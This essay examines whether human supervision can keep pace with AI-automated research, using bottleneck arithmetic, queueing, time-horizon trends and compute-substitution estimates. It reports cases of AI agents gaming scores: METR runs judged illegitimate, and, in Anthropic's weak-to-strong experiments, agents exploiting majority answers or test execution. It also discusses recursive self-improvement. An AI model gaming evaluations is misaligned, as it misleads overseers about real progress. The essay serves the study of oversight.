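# Whether AI-driven research can stay under human supervision, and when supervision becomes the bottleneck

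## What does it mean for people to supervise automated research?

In automated research, AI systems do some or all of the work that scientists and engineers used to do, from proposing ideas and writing the code for experiments to running them, reading the results and writing them up. Supervising this research means setting its goals, checking its results, and being able to stop or correct it. Most of the discussion concerns research on AI itself, which the leading AI companies now do partly with their own models. The same questions come up in mathematics, and in any field where a machine can produce findings faster than a person can read them.

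People often confuse two worries about human oversight of automated research. One is that oversight slows research down because work has to wait for a person. The other is that oversight stops working, so that people keep approving work but would no longer notice a serious error. Oversight is effective only if the person would notice such an error and could act on it. A laboratory can have either problem without the other.

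### One project, from question to decision

As a hypothetical example, a team at an AI company trains language models, the systems behind chatbots, on text from the web. The team suspects that filtering out more low-quality pages would produce a better model for the same money.

Somebody first has to choose that question over the many others the team could ask. A supervisor sets direction by ranking the candidates, ruling some out and capping what the team may spend. Models can already do part of this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes ways to track how much AI research is done by AI, cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard tests of a model's ability). In some cases the systems beat human experts.

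The team then designs a test in which it will train two models of the same size, one on each filter's output, and compare them on benchmarks it picks in advance. The supervisor can check that the comparison is fair and insist that the team write down beforehand what result would count against the filter. An hour of reading at this stage can catch a mistake that would waste the whole run if it were found one stage later.

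Running the test means keeping the code going across many machines, perhaps for days. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), a first attempt to list the tasks that make up AI research, breaks this stage into jobs such as monitoring a training run, spotting problems and getting the run working properly again. A supervisor can stop the run and can decide beforehand what the software may access. AI systems could also do much of the monitoring, though Chan and colleagues note that there is little data on how well they do it.

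Suppose the model with the stricter filter scores two points higher. This result is harder to interpret than to obtain, because it has more than one possible explanation. The filter may be better, or it may have accidentally let through more pages containing the benchmark's questions and answers, so that the model had in effect seen the test. To tell these explanations apart, a supervisor has to check the data and raw outputs as well as the summary, and may ask for another run.

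Accepting the result is a separate step, after which the team treats "the stricter filter is better" as known and stops testing it. Before accepting it, the supervisor can require a repeat of the test or a check by someone who had no part in the work. The last step is acting on the result, when the company trains its next large model with the new filter. The supervisor can authorise the change, refuse it, or allow it on a small model first.

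Published breakdowns of AI research tend to leave out accepting results and acting on them. Chan and colleagues stop at analysing results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a list that ends with communication and the study of other work. But accepting and acting probably matter most for supervision, because they are the steps at which an error in one experiment gets into whatever people build next.

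People seem to delegate more of the execution than the planning when they work with AI agents, which are systems that work through many-step tasks on their own. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026, and found that people made most of the planning decisions while its model, Claude, made most of the decisions about execution. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) similarly thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas. However, coding sessions are only a loose proxy for research projects.

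### Where the person stands

How much a supervisor can do at any stage depends on how they are involved. A person is *in the loop* when work waits for their approval at each step, such as before the agent launches a run and again before anyone uses the result. A person is *on the loop* when the work proceeds while they watch and can intervene. In a looser arrangement, people set the goal, let the agents work, and audit afterwards, for example by reading the final report and rerunning one experiment in ten. People are *out of the loop* when nobody reviews the work, for example when an agent's finding goes straight into the next training recipe.

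People can prevent less harm with each step back from approving actions in advance. Approval can stop a mistake before it happens. Watching helps only if the watcher spots the mistake before it does harm, which gets harder as agents become faster and more numerous. An audit comes after the fact, so it helps mainly with damage that people can still undo. Still, people don't need to approve every action, such as each line written to a log file. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies keep "permission lists", which record what AI systems may do and what level of human approval, if any, each kind of action requires. Actual supervision could still differ from the list.

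### How much of the work AI does

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses a separate scale to grade the division of labour, rating each of the sixty-odd tasks on its list from 0 to 5. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adapts that scale to report on the company's own research. The example tasks below are illustrations from the filter project, and neither organisation rated them.

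| Level | Who does what | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing | Managers settle among themselves how much of the budget goes to research on data |
| 1 | AI helps at the margins, with lookups or polishing | A researcher asks a model for earlier papers on filtering |
| 2 | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything | A researcher writes the filter's code with AI suggestions and checks every line |
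| 3 | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | An agent writes the training and scoring scripts; a researcher decides the design and fits them together |
| 4 | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects course and approves | An agent receives the request "compare these two filters", does the work and drafts the report, which a researcher corrects and approves |
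| 5 | AI works end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent notices a stalled training run, finds the fault and restarts the run |

The grades apply to individual tasks, so a single project can be at level 5 for monitoring and level 1 for choosing the question. Epoch AI says its ratings are quite subjective. It also warns that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, in which case a list of human tasks would not capture what they do.

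A level does not measure how well people oversee the research. Level 4 requires approval by definition, but a researcher can approve a level 4 report without reading it, and a company can audit level 5 work very carefully. Anthropic measures how well people oversee its agents separately from how much of the research AI performs.

### Three ways to become the bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input whose increase would speed up the whole process most. If agents finish forty experiments a day and the team can review eight, review is the bottleneck, because doubling the number of reviewers would double the number of reviewed results, while doubling the number of machines would only lengthen the queue. If the agents finish six a day, the same team can review them all, and review is not the bottleneck.

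The simplest way people become the bottleneck is by running out of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Human review also became the constraint for the company's programmers as Claude generated more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Adding reviewers or giving them less to review would help.

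More time does little to help a reviewer who cannot judge the work. Chan and colleagues give the example of a result that rests on novel mathematics. Toner and colleagues write that researchers already found it hard to fully understand what AI systems produced at the time. Such a reviewer needs training, a better explanation, or a tool that does part of the checking.

Supervision can also be slowed by a shortage of people with the authority to decide. Only certain people can make some decisions, such as whether to start a very expensive training run or release a model. If the committee that decides on releases meets once a month, a finished model may wait for weeks even though every member understood the evidence on the first day. Hiring more reviewers would not shorten that wait. The company could let somebody else decide, but the rule that reserves the decision for the committee may exist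 to prevent that.

A shortage of understanding can be harder to notice than a shortage of hours or authorised people. When there are too few hours or authorised people, work queues up and someone eventually complains. Reviewers who don't understand the work well enough to find fault with it may cause no queue, because they can approve a result in a minute.

### The oversight gap

Delays are therefore a poor measure of oversight, and Chan and colleagues offer a better one. On their definition, an actor has oversight of AI research to the extent that the actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it. They then distinguish the oversight that the research needs (*oversight demand*), the ability to provide it through expertise, staff time and monitoring tools (*oversight capacity*), and the oversight that people actually carry out (*oversight achieved*). The oversight gap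 is

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved.

The formula does not include capacity because capacity can go unused. A company may employ enough competent reviewers and still skip the checking, to save money or out of negligence. As a rough illustration, suppose a month of agent output needs 60 hours of competent checking, and the team has 40 hours available but uses only 15. The gap is 45 hours. The team could close 25 of those by using the time it already has, but closing the other 20 would take more people, better tools, or work that needs less checking. Real demand is much harder to determine, since how much checking is enough depends on how much risk and cost one will accept. Chan and colleagues avoid this difficulty by looking at changes in demand rather than its absolute level.

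Automation can raise or lower both the need for oversight and people's capacity to provide it. Less oversight is needed when agents make fewer errors, but more is needed when they produce more work per day or when more depends on the decisions being made. Agents leave detailed logs for people to inspect, and by taking over routine coding they could give researchers time to inspect them, although Chan and colleagues concede that researchers might spend that time making models more capable instead. Researchers who stop doing the work by hand may also lose the knowledge they need to find mistakes in it. The most direct evidence would come from counting how many pieces of AI-produced code and analysis turned out to be wrong, grouped by how closely people had checked them. Chan and colleagues propose this, and expect it to take companies more effort than any of their other measures for tracking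 oversight.

Human review can delay research without catching its errors. In one version of the filter project, company rules require a senior researcher's signature before any result counts. The researcher has thirty reports waiting, so the filter result sits for nine days. On the tenth, the researcher reads the one-page summary, sees a gain of two points and signs. The benchmark's questions were in the training data, but nobody opened the training data, and reading the summary could not have revealed the error.

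In the other version, agents may adopt any filter that beats the current one by a point, and the new filter enters the training recipe within an hour of the run. Nobody waits, so the project looks healthy by any measure of pace. The same error goes through, and because no step required a person to look, there is no unsigned form or missed deadline to reveal it. A company that tracked only turnaround times would notice a problem with the signature rule but not with the automatic one.

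### Why research on AI gets most of the attention

These definitions aren't specific to AI research, but automation has gone furthest there. Toner and colleagues give two reasons. Researchers at AI companies know the models well enough to choose tasks that suit them, and those companies naturally develop and test new models on the kind of work their own staff do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, a figure from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent evaluator and had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of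 the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

AI research differs from other research because its results feed back into the tools. Finding a new drug does not make AI agents more capable, but finding a better way to train models does, and the improved agents then take on the next round of research. Taken far enough, this leads to what Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. In 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Toner and colleagues report that some observers see the early stages of such a loop in the way companies use AI now, while others compare current use to the move from machine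 code to modern programming languages. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely an explosion is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and that preparation should start now.

Feedback gives supervisors less time to notice and respond, as Toner and colleagues point out, on top of any loss of understanding. It also lets an error in one experiment affect later ones. In the filter project, the benchmark score overstated how good the new model was. If the company uses that model to work on or check the next set of experiments, its researchers will trust it more than they should because of a test they believe they supervised.

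## When does human review set the pace of research?

A researcher might need half a day to check the filter result properly, looking at the training data as well as the summary. Whether this slows the research depends on how long everything else takes.

### The part that doesn't speed up

In an illustrative 100-day project, people's own work takes 10 days and everything else takes 90. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the 90 days shrink to 9 but people still need their 10, so the project takes 19 days and is about 5.3 times faster overall. If AI makes everything else a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days, a speedup of about 9.2 times. Even with infinitely fast AI, people's work would still take 10 days, so the speedup can never exceed ten times.

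Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If people account for a share *h* of project time and the rest runs *a* times faster, then

speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/a),

which stays below 1/h however large *a* becomes. Anthropic applies the law to organisations as well as to computers.

People become the bottleneck when they account for more than half of the remaining time, which happens when *a* exceeds (1 − h)/h. In the 100-day project, that threshold is nine. Until AI is nine times faster, doubling its speed again saves more days than doubling people's speed. After that, doubling people's speed saves more.

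A tenfold speedup is realistic for some single tasks. In one case Anthropic describes, an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause in about two hours. The company would normally have expected this to take two to three days. This is a single favourable example, and whole projects include many steps that go less well.

The human share is harder to estimate. Anthropic estimates that direction-setting makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If that were also its share of time, the maximum speedup would be somewhere between 11 and 100 times. But Amdahl's law uses the share of *elapsed* time, so a five-minute decision that waits three days for the right person counts as three days.

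### One research cycle

The same reasoning applies to a single experiment. Suppose a review takes 4 hours and has to finish before the next experiment can start. After a 160-hour experiment, the review is 2.4% of the cycle, so dropping it would save little time. After a 1-hour experiment, it is 80% of the cycle, and dropping it would make the cycle five times faster. Review can therefore become the main source of delay just because experiments get quicker, even if the reviewer works at the same speed.

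Those 4 hours also exclude any wait for a reviewer to come in. Machines run all 168 hours of the week, while a reviewer who works from nine to five, Monday to Friday, is there for 40. A result that arrives at a random time would wait about 15 hours on average, nearly four times as long as the review itself. That wait doesn't depend on how fast the reviewer reads, but a colleague reviewing from another time zone would shorten it.

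### Review as a queue

Most reviewers have more than one experiment to check. If ten reviewers each have 6 hours a day for reviewing, and each report takes half an hour, they can check 120 reports a day. But reports start to wait even when well under 120 arrive in a day, because they don't arrive evenly. A reviewer with nothing to read at ten o'clock can't save that hour for three o'clock, when several reports arrive at once.

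The waits below come from a standard queueing formula. It assumes that reports arrive at random, that review times vary around the half-hour average, and that all ten reviewers draw from one shared queue. The waits count only the hours set aside for reviewing.

| Reports arriving per day (illustrative) | Share of capacity in use | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | under a minute |
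| 96 | 80% | 6 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 50 minutes |
| 119 | 99% | nearly 6 hours |

An increase of about 4%, from 114 reports a day to 119, makes the average wait seven times longer. A company that wants quick reviews therefore has to leave its reviewers some idle time, which budget planners may see as waste.

When more than 120 reports arrive a day, the backlog keeps growing. At 150 a day, it grows by 30 reports each working day and reaches 600 after 20 working days, so a new report then waits five working days before its review starts. Adding more agents would only make the backlog grow faster.

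If agents must wait for approval before continuing, the research moves at 120 reports a day, however many agents the company runs. If they continue without it, the research keeps its pace, but the backlog grows by 15 hours of unread reports a day.

### Sampling, batching and parallel projects

If the team reads a random one in five reports, the same ten people can cover 600 reports a day. Suppose 5% of reports contain a serious error and a reviewer notices the error in 60% of the bad reports they read. Of the 30 bad reports each day, about 6 are in the sample, and reviewers catch between 3 and 4 of them. Sampling is poor protection against any one error, which has an 88% chance of getting through, but it is much better at exposing a recurring fault. If all 30 errors come from the same bug in the agents' code, reviewers have about a 98% chance of catching at least one of them on the first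 day.

Batching saves time because reviewers only have to understand a shared setup once. Suppose they spend 20 of the 30 minutes understanding how an experiment was set up and 10 on its result. Ten reports that share a setup then take 2 hours together instead of 5 hours separately, and the team's capacity rises from 120 reports a day to 300. But the first report has to wait for the tenth, and if the shared setup is wrong, the agents will have wasted ten experiments before anyone looks.

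Agents can also work on other projects while a result waits for review. If an experiment takes 1 hour and its review takes 4, a single project leaves the machines idle 80% of the time, and rotating among five projects would keep them busy. But reviewing one finished experiment an hour takes four reviewers working at once. A lone reviewer still gets through one experiment every 4 hours, however many projects are running. Parallel work also doesn't shorten a line of research in which each experiment depends on the one before. Twenty such steps, at 5 hours each, still take 100 hours.

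### When a check is worth its delay

Some of these reports may not need a reader at all. Making work wait for a review is worthwhile when

(chance of a serious error) × (chance the reviewer catches it) × (loss avoided) > cost of the reviewer + cost of waiting.

With the same 5% chance of error and 60% catch rate, 3 reviews in every 100 prevent a loss. A review is therefore worth 300 dollars on average if the loss would be 10,000 dollars, and 3 dollars if it would be 100. If half an hour of the reviewer's time costs 50 dollars and the wait costs another 40, the review costs 90 dollars in total. That is well worth spending to protect 10,000 dollars, but not to protect 100. The review breaks even when the loss would be 3,000 dollars.

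A team that can't read every report would therefore do better to choose reports by what is at stake than purely at random. It would still want to check a few at random, because people will sometimes misjudge which reports are important.

The cost of waiting depends on the length of the queue. At an illustrative 20 dollars for each hour of delay, the review that guards against a 10,000-dollar loss is worthwhile only if the delay is under twelve and a half hours. It is still worthwhile at 119 reports a day, when the wait is nearly six hours, but not with a backlog of five working days. So a check can stop being worthwhile simply because the agents have become more productive. The company could then drop the check or hire enough reviewers to make it worthwhile again.

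Letting the work go ahead while somebody reads the report avoids most of the cost of waiting, but some damage may be done before the reviewer objects. If half of a $10,000 loss would be unrecoverable by then, advance approval is worth an extra $150 on average, more than the $40 the wait costs. If people can fully undo the error, advance approval has no benefit over a prompt review afterwards.

In this calculation, the catch rate measures how effective the oversight is. The senior researcher who read only the summary of the filter result had a catch rate of zero, so the nine-day wait gave no protection. Review also becomes less valuable as agents improve and make fewer mistakes. At an error chance of 1%, the review that was worth 300 dollars is worth 60, less than it costs. But Chan and colleagues point out that faster AI progress could raise the stakes of individual decisions. If the possible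 loss rose to 50,000 dollars over the same period, the review would be worth 300 dollars again.

None of this works well for losses that nobody can sensibly put a value on, such as the release of a dangerous model. Even a small chance of a very large loss can outweigh any ordinary loss from waiting, so whether to wait depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows.

### Longer runs between reviews

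The number of reviews also depends on how much an agent can do before it needs a person. METR tracks this with the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and tested models on the same ones. The horizon measures the task's difficulty, not the agent's running time, so the crash that Claude diagnosed in two hours would count as a task of two to three days.

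The horizon, meaning the length of tasks that AI models can finish, measured in human working time, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

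If a project would take a skilled person 160 hours, an agent that hands over after every hour's worth of work produces 160 handovers, and one that hands over after every 40 hours' worth produces 4. Suppose each review takes 15 minutes to get back into the project, plus 3 minutes for every hour of work it covers. Switching from 1-hour to 40-hour runs then cuts the total review time from 48 hours to 9, but lengthens each review from 18 minutes to 135. Even longer runs can't bring the total below 8 hours, because somebody still has to check all 160 hours of work. If longer chains of reasoning are harder to follow, so that checking the 40-hour runs takes 17 minutes per hour of work instead of 3, the saving nearly disappears.

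Mistakes also waste more work in long runs. By definition, a model fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, and an error in the first hour can spoil all the hours that follow. Some failures also look like successes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR finding that on tasks longer than eight hours in METR's earlier test set, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate, for example because the agent had gamed the scoring. Agents may have less to gain from gaming a score in a company's own research than on a benchmark. But if 16% of reports contained a serious error instead of 5%, a 90-dollar review would pay for itself when such an error caused a loss of about 940 dollars, rather than 3,000.

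The trend is more certain than the length of any one horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours, which would mean roughly 2 to 9 handovers for the 160-hour project. Long tasks are especially hard to measure. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that when Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours early in the year, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

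Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Early doublings may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly handovers will become less frequent.

A bigger doubt is whether the horizon describes everyday research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates built on METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's work. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates are 33 times the task length found inside OpenAI and 41 times that found inside Google. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. At 16 minutes, the 160-hour project would need 600 handovers instead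 of 4. The gap is partly due to the stricter success rate, but real work is also messier than a benchmark.

Much of that messy work has no checkable answer, and this is the work that most needs a human reviewer. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and that its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. The best, by Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar". Longer horizons on checkable tasks may therefore remove the handovers that were easiest to review and leave people with the hard ones.

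### What the arithmetic leaves out

All these calculations are for cases where machine time is plentiful. If chips are scarce and the team has already approved more experiments than it can run, an extra day of review delays nothing, because the machines can run other approved experiments. Computing power is then the bottleneck, and review takes up only the reviewers' time.

The calculations also treat reviewers only as a filter for errors, but reviewers learn from what they read and sometimes change the plan. Suppose one review in fifty leads somebody to drop a line of work that would have wasted 5,000 dollars. That adds 100 dollars to the average value of a review, enough to justify even the review that guarded against a 100-dollar loss. The size of this benefit depends on whether people still choose research directions better than the models do.

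Reviewers also learn by reviewing, so one who has followed a project from the start is more likely to notice when a result looks wrong than one who sees every fifth report. If a company skips the reviews that cost more than they save today, its reviewers may catch only 30% of serious errors a year later, instead of 60%. Each remaining check on a 10,000-dollar loss would then be worth 150 dollars instead of 300.

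## What happens when experiments become cheap?

If comparing two filters costs $10,000 and takes a week, a team can reasonably spend a day discussing whether to do it, because the day adds little delay and the discussion may save the money. If the same comparison costs $5 and takes five minutes, the discussion takes far longer and costs far more than the test. Cheap, fast experiments therefore make it reasonable to try things without thinking about them first, as well as exposing the delay of human review.

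### Trying instead of choosing

Suppose one idea in 50 works when a team tests whatever comes to mind, and one in 10 works when a researcher first spends two hours, worth 200 dollars, choosing each idea. Finding a working idea then takes an average of 50 tests without careful choice, or 10 tests and 2,000 dollars of the researcher's time with it. If each test costs 10,000 dollars, a working idea costs 500,000 dollars without careful choice and 102,000 dollars with it. If each test costs 5 dollars, a working idea costs 250 dollars without careful choice and 2,050 dollars with it.

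These sums leave out the time it takes to read the results. In this example, trial is cheaper only if running a test and interpreting its result together cost less than 50 dollars. Half an hour of a researcher's time costs that much, so if a person has to spend that long on every result, trial is not cheaper even when experiments are free. It is cheaper only where a machine can also score the results.

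Cheap tests also make approval in advance less valuable. With the 5% chance of error and 60% catch rate from earlier, a check that only prevents a wasted run is worth 3% of the run's price, or 300 dollars for the expensive comparison and 15 cents for the cheap one. This applies only to well-contained experiments, because an agent with access to live systems can do damage unrelated to the price of the run. Accepting a wrong result, however, does the same harm whatever the test cost. A bad filter does as much harm in the next training recipe if it came from a five-minute run, so it makes sense to move the checking from before the run to after it.

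When experiments become cheap, people have more results to check, and a larger share of those results are wrong. If agents test 1,000 unselected ideas, of which 20 work, and 5% of the others look good by luck, the team gets 69 apparent successes, and 49 of them are false. If researchers had chosen the ideas well enough for 100 of the 1,000 to work, only about three in ten apparent successes would be false. Agents can easily rerun all 69, and only two or three of the 49 false ones should succeed again. But a rerun repeats any flaw in the test itself, such as benchmark questions that appear in the training data.

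### Karpathy's loop

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, showed how much trial and error is possible when a machine scores the results. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes an AI agent that ran 700 experiments in two days on the training code of a small language model. It found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. According to Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, each run lasted exactly five minutes, and the agent judged it by a single number, a measure of how well the model predicted text held back from training. A person spending half an hour on each result would have needed 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, to review them all.

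People supervised this work mainly by setting it up. Karpathy told the agent in its instructions what to do, what to leave alone, and when to stop and report. The agent could edit only one file. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a similar result on company data, a 19% gain after 37 experiments in one night.

Critics replied that AI companies had used automated search, known as AutoML, for years. Karpathy answered that older systems were far weaker because they could not write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments as a language model can. The critics have a point about novelty, but the effect on human time doesn't depend on whether the method is new. The experiment's small scale is a more serious limitation. The whole training setup was 630 lines of code, and a five-minute run favours changes that improve results quickly, which may not be the ones that matter in a run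 of several months.

Andrej Karpathy had spent months tuning a similar setup by hand before an agent found improvements overnight that he had missed. He concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the loop wherever an objective measure exists, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. He expects weaker gains in areas that feel "softer".

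### A safety problem with a score

Anthropic tried the same approach on the less tidy problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

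The comparison somewhat favors the agents. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, while the agents put in 800. The people were also tuning four existing methods, whereas the agents could invent their own. Even so, $22 an hour is far less than a researcher costs, and a company could run many more than nine agents.

People chose the problem and the scoring rule with automation in mind. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they picked small models partly to keep each training run under two hours. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as looking inside the model or reweighting the data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Brief direction from a person helped more than a detailed workflow, which made the agents perform worse.

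Anthropic suggests that many cheap attempts might make up for weak research judgement by "brute force". But the agents also used their attempts to game the score. On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On coding problems, one ran the code against tests and read off the answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often agents could submit work for scoring didn't solve the problem unless the limit was as strict as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

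The results the agents obtained honestly didn't always carry over either. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which it had not been developed on. The next best scored 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. The researchers also tried another of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems. The gain was half a point, too small to tell from noise. They suspect they applied the method poorly, and they tried only one. Still, choosing methods by cheap tests had favoured those that suited the tests, and this became clear only in a more expensive test. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in safety research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

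### Lower prices and bigger bills

The price of an agent's work is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, about six times as fast as the price of computing power. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases the figure on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. The cost of real research may not fall at the same rate.

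An experiment also needs chip time. If it uses 50 dollars of agent work and 50 dollars of chip time, a 13-fold fall in the price of agents lowers the total only to 54 dollars, 93% of which is chip time. Better software lowers the chip cost too. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that training a model to a given capability takes about six times less computing power each year. Experiments on a model of fixed ability therefore get much cheaper, but those on models close to the best available may not.

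Cheaper experiments don't mean that companies spend less. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's costs for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The figure covers more than research, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic spent on experiments. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, predicts that scientific laboratories will also spend more on agents as the agents are given longer and harder tasks.

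How much checking people have to do depends partly on how researchers spend the savings. If the price of an experiment falls tenfold and the budget stays the same, a team can run ten times as many experiments, but it then has ten times as many results to review. If it instead runs the same number of experiments at ten times the size, the review load hardly changes. If those larger experiments also take longer, people can still do their work while the experiments run, without adding to the delay.

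### Does computing power become the limit?

Anthropic argues that progress in large-scale research depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments researchers can run at once and how quickly they get results. If computing power is the scarcest resource, faster or more numerous researchers, human or AI, will soon be waiting for chips. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, called expensive experiments the strongest objection to the idea that AI progress will suddenly accelerate, though not a decisive one. He also said human approval could be a bottleneck, and thought it could be a very sensible one.

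Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour would grow 900-fold, while computing power would grow as usual. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint (*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, 2025). One said that experiments were already waiting for chips.

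The five researchers Forethought interviewed in March 2024 expected small experiments to benefit most, because writing the code accounts for much of their cost. But small experiments can mislead. One researcher pointed out that training on human feedback worked for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2. The researchers also disagreed about how much better experiment design could save. One thought people already chose experiments well, while another thought a few experiments produced most of the value and AI could find more of those. Forethought found the five through its own contacts and interviewed them before AI agents could do much of this work, so their range of estimates is a set of informed guesses.

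Economists describe the issue with an equation for research effort:

effort = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

*K* is computing power for research, *L* is research labour, γ sets their relative weight, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. If computing power stays fixed, more labour can keep raising research effort when σ is above 1, but only towards a ceiling when σ is below 1. With equal weights, that ceiling is about 32 times the current pace if σ is 0.83, and five or six times if σ is 0.7, an estimate for labour and machinery in American manufacturing.

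Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted towards computing power as its price fell relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. They got a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. When they instead assumed that research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, they got a σ of about zero, which means that labour can't replace such experiments at all. The results differ because raw computing power became cheaper relative to wages, while these experiments became more expensive as the largest models grew.

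Neither estimate is very reliable. Both come from only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In effect, this assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

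Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had answered the argument about frontier experiments a few months earlier. It points out that the number of these experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If frontier experiments were a bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and it didn't. Forethought also argues that estimates from factories measure the effect of having more workers but not smarter ones, and that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. There are also several routes to better AI, and any one of them could be enough if it avoids the bottleneck. Forethought puts σ for AI research between about 0.83 and 1, so chips would limit progress only late in an acceleration.

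The reply about the past ten years is a strong answer to the claim that labour can't replace frontier experiments at all, but a weaker guide to what happens when labour grows and compute doesn't. A comment on the forum version of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that compute for experiments varied about 100-million-fold over 13 years, while frontier AI labour varied by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The record therefore mostly shows compute growing faster than labour, the opposite of the case in dispute. Newer work hasn't settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour and experimental compute as separate possible bottlenecks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental compute out of its model. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*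 proposes a more direct test, in which companies would give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare their results.

In the meantime, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a rough way to turn faster labour into faster progress. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, was responding to a poll in which the median Anthropic researcher reported producing four times as much with the company's Mythos model. It assumes that

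speed of AI research = (speedup of labour)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45.

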